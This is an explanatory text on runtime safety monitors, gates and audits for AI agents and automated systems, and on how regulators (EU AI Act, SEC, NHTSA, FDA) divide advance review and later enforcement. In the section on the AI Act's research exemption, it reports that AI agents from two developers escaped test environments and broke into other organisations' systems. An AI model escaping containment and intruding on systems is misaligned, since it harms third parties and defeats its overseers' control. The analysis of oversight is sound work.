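> 20² / (2 × 5) = 40 metres

The module checks the car ten times a second, and between checks the complex controller could accelerate by up to 3 metres per second squared. By the next check, the car could be 2 metres closer to the wall and travelling at 20.3 metres per second. It would then need 41.2 metres to stop, so the module must switch when the wall is less than about 43.2 metres away. At 42 metres the car can still stop, but it might not be able to if the module waits for the next check.

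The complex controller can also be a human. Hobbs and colleagues describe a student pilot who lost consciousness in an F-16 over Arizona in May 2016. As the aircraft dived, its automatic ground-collision avoidance system levelled the wings and pulled up, recovering less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

A decision module that switches too early is safe but wastes the complex controller's abilities. Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026) address this in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction* for a robot that must stay within a metre of its path. Before deployment, they calculate which states are recoverable on bends of different sharpness. At runtime, the module considers only upcoming bends, which leaves the robot's learned controller more freedom than a calculation that covers every possible bend. Each decision takes 0.028 milliseconds on average.

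Engineers usually prove in advance that the simple controller is safe, but *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) shows that runtime checks can replace this proof.

*Operational Hallucination and Safety Drift in AI Agents* (2026) describes how to adapt such methods to AI agents built on language models as an open question. One difficulty is that an agent may have no simple substitute that can finish its task. The benefits office has one, because caseworkers can decide applications by hand, but they need enough time. If 4,000 people apply on the same day and caseworkers can decide 400 applications a day, they must take over by the end of day 20 to meet the 30-day deadline. With only one application, they could wait until the last day.

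### What a gate and an audit catch together

Suppose people attempt 1,000 violations of rule A. The gate stops 90% of them, so 100 unlawful payments go out. The office then audits a random 5% of its payment records and finds about 5 of the 100.

The office can estimate the total by dividing 5 by 0.05, which gives 100. The estimate is rough, because finding 5 is consistent with a total anywhere from about 30 to 230, but it is enough to show that the gate lets through many payments it should stop. The audit does little to correct the problem, because even if the office recovers the money from all 5 payments, about 95 others remain undiscovered.

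This calculation assumes that the auditor recognises every violation in the sample. Suppose the gate and the auditor both count an identity as verified once the applicant uploads a readable passport scan, although the law requires the office to compare the photograph with the applicant. The gate allows every attempt that uses a stolen passport, and the auditor marks the payment as lawful. The table shows what happens if none, 200 or all of the attempts exploit this misreading. The gate still stops 90% of the others.

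| | None | 200 | All 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stopped by the gate | 900 | 720 | 0 |
| Unlawful payments | 100 | 280 | 1,000 |
| Found by the audit | 5 | 4 | 0 |
| Audit's estimate of unlawful payments | 100 | 80 | 0 |

With 200 such attempts, unlawful payments nearly triple while the audit's estimate falls. With 1,000, the audit finds nothing wrong. Auditing every record wouldn't help, because the auditor would apply the same misreading to all of them.

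### When layers fail together

Drawing the audit sample at random keeps the choice of records independent of what the gate missed, but the auditor's judgement may still depend on the gate's rules.

Yu and colleagues found that the gate and the reference rules in their own study misread the airline's policy in the same way. The policy says that basic economy flights cannot be modified, but it lets passengers change to a different cabin on the same flights. The gate blocked both kinds of change. When the researchers replayed the gate's rules on the airline conversations recorded without it, the reference rules agreed with all 228 refusals.

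The researchers discovered it by having a language model judge a set of refusals against the full policy, then checking its objections against the records. They found four wrongly refused cabin changes. The judge had objected to three for the right reason, but in the fourth it misread the clause the same way the gate did. It also made many unrelated errors, so a different reader can help find possible mistakes but can't confirm them alone.

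Layers can also share data. According to *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017), the original Simplex design protects only against faults in the complex controller. If the speed sensor in the earlier example reports 10 metres per second instead of 20, the decision module calculates a stopping distance of 10 metres instead of 40. It then switches to the verified brake controller too late to prevent the crash. Sha adds that faults in the complex software must not be able to corrupt the simple controller or prevent it from running on time.

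Even separate layers of checking may fail on the same difficult cases. Suppose a program and a caseworker each miss 10% of forged passports. Out of 1,000 forgeries, about 10 will get past both if their errors are independent, but 100 will if the same skilful forgeries fool both.

The office can make shared failures less likely by giving the audit to someone who did not write the gate's specification and having them check against the law itself. The auditor should also use data that the gate didn't, such as the bank's statements.

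### From a finding to a new check

An audit can reveal a fault in the rules as well as in a single decision. Yu and colleagues had a language model judge a sample of 160 changes, then checked the cases where it disagreed with their reference rules. The rules had missed agents refunding money to the wrong card and exchanging an item for the same item. After they added two reference rules, the measured violation rate for retail with the gate rose from 3.3% to 6.9%, although the agents' behaviour hadn't changed. The gate had no rule against either action, so it would still allow both until someone corrected it.

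A correction can introduce new faults. Shivakumar and colleagues give the example of an agent that is allowed to delete objects A and B once each. The gate goes through a list of permissions in order and uses the first that fits. The list first permits one deletion of B, then one of A. If an engineer widens the first permission to cover either object, deleting A uses up that permission, and the agent can then delete A again but not B.

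Agenra therefore checks each revised policy before use. In a test on 51 revisions, it certified all 21 that preserved every legitimate sequence of actions and none of the 30 that didn't. A certified revision can still allow forbidden actions, so engineers must check for those separately. For example, raising the limit on emails to Alice from one to two preserves every legitimate sequence but also allows a second email.

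If the benefits office discovers its misreading about passport scans, it could proceed as follows:

1. A lawyer and an engineer change the specification to require a matching photograph.
2. Engineers change the program so that verify(x) sets V(x) to true only after a match, and prove rule A again under the new definition.
3. They replay last year's records to find payments the new rule would have refused. Staff examine these for past breaches and for lawful payments that the new rule would wrongly block.
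4. After release, the auditor draws a new sample, because the old estimate of unlawful payments applied to the old gate.

If last year's log doesn't show whether the photographs matched, the office can't tell from the replay which payments were lawful. It would then have to re-examine any stored passports it still has and start recording the result of each comparison.

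## How regulators divide the work between the three checks

The law may require the benefits office to carry out some of these checks. Regulators can demand evidence before a system goes into use, require controls and monitoring while it runs, or wait for harm and then punish whoever caused it.

### Rules in advance or liability afterwards

Shavell (1983), in *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety*, compared safety rules set in advance with liability, which makes people pay for the harm they cause. The economist published the final version in 1984. In his analysis, the choice depends on four questions:

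1. Who knows more about the risk, the regulator or the firm?
2. Could the firm pay for all the harm it might do?
3. Would the victims sue?
4. What would each system cost to run?

Suppose a software supplier can spend €50,000 on a test that cuts the chance of a €1 million harm from 10% to 2%. The test reduces the expected harm by €80,000, so a supplier that expects to pay for any harm will run it. But a supplier that owns only €500,000 can't lose more than that, so the test saves it only €40,000. That is less than the test costs, so the supplier has no financial reason to run it. The same is true if the supplier is rich but victims would sue only half the time. A regulator can solve both problems by requiring the test.

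But the regulator may not know which suppliers need the test. If it cuts another supplier's risk from 1% to 0.5%, it costs €50,000 and prevents only €5,000 of expected harm. Suppliers often know more about their own risks, and liability lets them act on that knowledge. Liability can also cost less to run. Shavell later listed its expenses as legal services, litigants' time and the courts. These arise mainly after harm has occurred, while a regulator also has to inspect firms that would never have caused any.

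In *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (1984), Shavell concluded that neither liability nor regulation controls risks well alone, and that using both is generally better. A regulator can set a minimum standard for everyone, and liability gives the riskier firms a reason to do more.

These arguments favour advance rules for the benefits office. The state can usually afford compensation, but a person who loses €80 a month may never learn that software misread her payslip, and she is unlikely to hire a lawyer if she does. Liability may also deter a government department less than a company, because taxpayers pay the damages.

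### High-risk systems under the EU AI Act

The law firm Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows the text of the EU's AI Act after this year's changes. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes deciding who is eligible for essential public benefits, so the list would cover the office's approval model. The Act probably doesn't cover the hand-written payment program, because an "AI system" under the Act must infer how to produce its outputs.

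Most duties fall on the provider, which develops the system, or has it developed, and releases it under its own name. Others fall on the deployer, which uses the system. An office that builds its own model is both provider and deployer.

Before release, the provider must test the system against metrics and probabilistic thresholds it defined in advance. The Act doesn't set these thresholds, so one provider could accept a 5-point gap in approval rates and another a 10-point gap, if each could justify its choice. The provider then carries out or arranges a conformity assessment, which checks whether the system meets the Act's requirements.

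| System | Who assesses it |
|---|---|
| Benefits, hiring, credit scoring and most other listed uses | The provider |
| Biometrics, such as identifying people remotely by their faces | An independent "notified body", or the provider if it has fully applied recognised standards |
| AI in products with their own EU safety laws, such as lifts | Whoever those laws specify |

The provider of a benefits model therefore assesses itself. It checks that its quality management system meets the Act's requirements, examines its technical documentation, and confirms that its development process and monitoring plans match that documentation. It then signs a declaration that the system complies, and takes legal responsibility for it.

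A notified body can also demand further tests, run its own, and examine the trained model if nothing else is sufficient. The European Commission can extend this kind of assessment to benefits and the other listed uses. Until it does, the first outsider to examine the evidence for a benefits model may be a regulator investigating a complaint.

A public office must also assess how the system could affect people's fundamental rights before first using it, and send the results to the regulator.

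The Act's other duties apply mainly once the system is in use:

- Logging. The system must be able to record events automatically throughout its life. The Act specifies which details to record only for remote biometric identification, so a benefits system's logs could still omit the withdrawn identity checks that an auditor needs for rule A.
- Human oversight. The deployer must assign competent people who can override the system or stop it. For remote biometric identification, two people must normally confirm a match before anyone acts on it, which makes their approval a gate. For benefits, the Act requires only that people be able to intervene, although EU data protection law also restricts fully automated decisions.
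- Post-market monitoring. The provider must collect data on the system's performance and evaluate whether it still complies. The deployer must monitor it too, and suspend its use if it appears to present a serious enough risk.
- Incident reporting. Providers must report serious incidents, which include deaths and breaches of EU laws that protect fundamental rights. The limit is usually 15 days, but ten for a death and two for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure.

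The reporting deadlines run from the day the provider or deployer becomes aware of the incident. If a monitor needs 13 months of decisions to establish that the model favours one ethnic group, the 15-day deadline may start to run only after that. An office that monitors badly might never become aware of the incident, so the deadline would never start to run, though the office would then be breaking its duty to monitor.

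A substantial modification requires a new conformity assessment. A modification is substantial if it affects compliance and the provider did not plan for it in the original assessment, or if it gives the system a new purpose. If the office makes such a change to a model it bought, it becomes the provider and takes over the provider's duties.

An assessment can remain valid while a model's weights change if the provider's original documentation describes how the model will learn and how this will affect its performance. The legal approval can therefore remain in force after the technical evidence for it is out of date, unless the plan includes tests for each new version.

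### Why the EU postponed these duties

The high-risk rules were due to take effect on 2 August 2026 for the listed uses and on 2 August 2027 for AI in regulated products. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which became Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, moved these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. Lawmakers said they delayed the rules mainly because the technical standards and guidance that tell providers how to comply were late, and so were the national authorities that would supervise them. Keeping the original dates would have raised costs before the means to make the rules work were in place.

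A system released before the new date does not have to comply until its design changes significantly. Systems for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case, so a benefits model released in November 2027 could run for more than two and a half years without meeting the requirements. This exemption gives providers a reason to release early and then avoid improvements that would end it.

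Lawyers also disagree about how far the Act applies before release. It exempts research, testing and development done before a system or model goes on the market, except for testing in real-world conditions. The question became urgent in 2026, when AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic got out of test environments and broke into other organisations' systems. The Next Web reported in October that some lawyers thought the research exemption covered such tests.

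Their argument is strongest if the developer had not yet released the model and meant the test to be a simulation. The opposing argument is that a test takes place in real-world conditions if it breaks into a real company's computers, whatever the developer intended. The exemption also ends when a model goes on the market, so it is harder to apply to later tests of the same model. The Commission may soon have to take a position, since Reuters reported in December that the Commission planned to investigate both companies.

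### Market-access rules and Knight Capital

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted a market-access rule in 2010 that requires gates at American brokers that send orders directly to exchanges. These brokers need controls reasonably designed to block orders that exceed preset financial limits or look erroneous or duplicated. They must review the controls at least once a year, and the chief executive must certify each year that the controls comply with the rule.

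The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) describes what happened at Knight, a broker that handled about 10% of trading in American shares. Knight's program SMARS, which split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges, still contained code that Knight had stopped using in 2003. In 2005, Knight moved the function that made this code stop once it had filled a customer's order, but didn't retest the code afterwards.

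In July 2012, Knight installed new software on SMARS's servers, but a technician missed one of the eight. The new software reused a setting that had once activated the old code, so on 1 August the eighth server ran the old code and kept sending orders after the customers' orders had been filled. In 45 minutes, 212 customer orders led to 4 million trades, and Knight lost more than $460 million.

Knight had gates, but most checked orders before they reached SMARS, so SMARS could send erroneous orders straight to the market. The SEC noted that Knight could have compared the orders leaving SMARS with those entering it. The account that accumulated the unwanted shares had a $2 million limit, but no software blocked orders when the account exceeded it.

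Knight's monitoring also failed, because its main tool showed the firm's positions after each trade but sent no alerts, so staff had to know the limits to notice a breach. Before the market opened, another system had sent 97 emails with an error message that named the old code, but staff didn't usually read such emails. Engineers then made the problem worse by removing the new software from the seven working servers, which then ran the old code too.

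Knight had reviewed its controls and concluded that they met the rule. The first review mostly listed the existing controls and confirmed that they worked, without considering what would happen if SMARS malfunctioned. The chief executive's certificate was also defective, because it stated that Knight had "processes" to comply with the rule, not that its controls complied. The SEC treated this unintentional drafting error as a violation, although correct wording would not have prevented any of the trades.

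Knight agreed to pay $12 million, less than 3% of its trading loss, without admitting or denying the findings. The SEC (2013) called the case its first enforcement action under the rule. Knight already had a strong financial reason to prevent such a failure, so the threat of a larger fine would probably have made little difference. An outside reviewer who asked how Knight would stop a faulty SMARS might have helped more.

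### Vehicle recalls and Waymo

American carmakers certify that each car they make meets federal standards, which set requirements and test procedures for equipment such as brakes, lights and airbags. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) does not approve models before sale. It buys and tests some cars, investigates crashes and complaints, and can order a recall for a safety defect or a breach of a standard. Makers start most recalls themselves, under NHTSA's oversight.

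This system suits requirements that a physical test can check, such as braking distance. Because the standards mostly cover equipment, a driverless taxi can comply with them without passing a federal test of how well it drives. States can add their own controls. California, for example, requires companies to get permits before carrying passengers in driverless cars.

California barred Waymo from freeways on 11 November 2026. Sataua reported that several of the company's cars had entered a construction closure and one had tried to get around highway patrol cars holding back traffic. Waymo said nobody was hurt and no car crashed, but California could restrict the cars for dangerous behaviour without waiting for an injury.

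By 30 November, Waymo had also issued two safety recalls, one of which had no fix yet, according to Carscoops' *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (2026). A recall of driving software often means an update, which can reach a whole fleet much faster than garage repairs could. Until the update is ready, though, the fault remains, and the company or a regulator has to keep the cars out of situations where it could cause harm.

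### Medical AI

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has to authorise most AI medical devices before sale. Under the most common route, 510(k), a maker has to show that its device is "substantially equivalent" to one already on the market. Makers of new types of device can use the De Novo route, which requires independent evidence of safety and effectiveness.

The 510(k) route clears a device by comparing it with an older one, which may itself have been cleared through a similar comparison, so weak evidence can pass from one device to the next. *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* reports how few cleared AI devices were tested for their effect on patients.

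A maker can also ask the FDA to approve future changes in advance. The maker submits a plan describing the changes, how it will test each new version and what results each version must achieve. If the FDA authorises the plan, the maker can release those updates without a new application. The EU treats planned changes similarly, but there the provider of a benefits model reviews its own plan.

After authorisation, makers must report certain harms and malfunctions, and doctors can report them voluntarily. Recalls provide some evidence of how well the advance checks work. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, *JAMA Health Forum*, 2025) examined 950 devices authorised by the FDA and found 182 recalls affecting 60 devices, mostly for errors in diagnosis or measurement. About 43% of the recalls began within a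 year of clearance, roughly twice the rate for all 510(k) devices.

The odds of a recall were 2.8 times as high for devices without reported clinical validation, and 5.9 times as high for devices from publicly traded companies. Lee and colleagues suggest that investor pressure may lead these companies to launch too early. Another possible reason is that their devices are more widely used, which gives doctors more chances to notice a fault.

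A later study found a weaker link with missing evidence. Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, followed 903 devices, of which makers had recalled 43. The simple comparison looks striking:

| Clinical performance study | Devices | Recalled |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | 505 | 2.6% |
| No | 218 | 7.8% |
| No information | 180 | 7.2% |

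Much of the difference disappeared when the researchers accounted for other characteristics, such as whether a device combined software with hardware. For a typical device with no reported problems, they estimated a 3.7% chance of recall within a year if it had a clinical study and a 4.9% chance if it didn't. Both estimates are very uncertain, with ranges of about 1% to 13% and 2% to 17%.

Neither study can show that more testing would have prevented the recalls, because companies that run clinical studies may also be more careful in other ways. Recalls are also an imperfect measure of safety. Lee and colleagues could not count faults that makers fixed with ordinary software updates, and a dangerous device that nobody monitors may never be recalled.

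### What the law accepts as evidence

| System | Main evidence before use | Who judges it first | Main checks later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benefits model in the EU | Test results and a documented process | The provider | Monitoring, incident reports, inspections |
| American stockbroker | Documented controls and a chief executive's certificate | The broker | Gates on orders, yearly reviews, SEC enforcement |
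| American car | A certificate that it meets standards with defined tests | The maker | NHTSA tests, investigations, recalls |
| American medical AI | A comparison with an older device, or evidence of safety and effectiveness | The FDA | Reports of harm, recalls |

None of these regimes requires a mathematical proof. The laws rely on standards such as "acceptable" risk and "reasonably designed" controls, and someone has to judge whether a system meets them. A proof can still support part of the case that a system complies. For example, Knight could have required that the shares SMARS had bought or had on order for a customer never exceed what the customer had requested. This is a safety property, and engineers could prove that a small gate at the exit from SMARS enforces it.

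A documented process is the easiest kind of evidence to produce without making a system safer. Knight had periodic reviews, written procedures and a signed certificate, yet nobody had examined the part that failed. Tests are harder to pass with paperwork alone, but Volkswagen's software passed them by detecting when it was being tested.

### Heavier advance review or heavier enforcement

The case for more advance review is strongest when harm is fast, hard to reverse or hard to notice. Knight lost its money before most investigations could have begun. Someone with a wrong diagnosis may not learn that software caused it, and a later recall can't undo the months she went without treatment. Enforcement can also take a long time after regulators and makers know about a fault. When Lee and colleagues finished collecting data, 108 of the 182 recalls were still open, 20 of them for more than three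 years.

Opponents can point to the EU's delay. Regulators need standards and trained staff before they can review anything, and both can arrive years late. A review also imposes costs on safe and unsafe suppliers alike. If every significant change requires a new review, suppliers may put off improvements, including some that would make the system safer.

Enforcement after deployment can use evidence from how a system operated. A review before deployment is unlikely to cover every freeway closure a driverless car will meet, but California regulators could respond to what Waymo's cars did. Enforcement can also concentrate on companies whose systems cause problems.

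Checking a system after deployment works only if someone detects problems and has the power to stop them. An agency that waits for complaints can miss most violations, as happened with New York City's hiring-audit law. Benefits applicants are poorly placed to detect violations because each knows only about their own refusal.

Lee and colleagues propose either requiring prospective tests, which follow patients forward in time, or granting clearances that expire unless the maker supplies confirming data. An expiring clearance also seems a good compromise for a benefits model. A regulator could allow a benefits office to use the model to decide a limited number of applications for a year and have caseworkers decide a random sample again. If the office didn't supply the results, or the results were poor, its permission would end without the regulator having to prove a violation.
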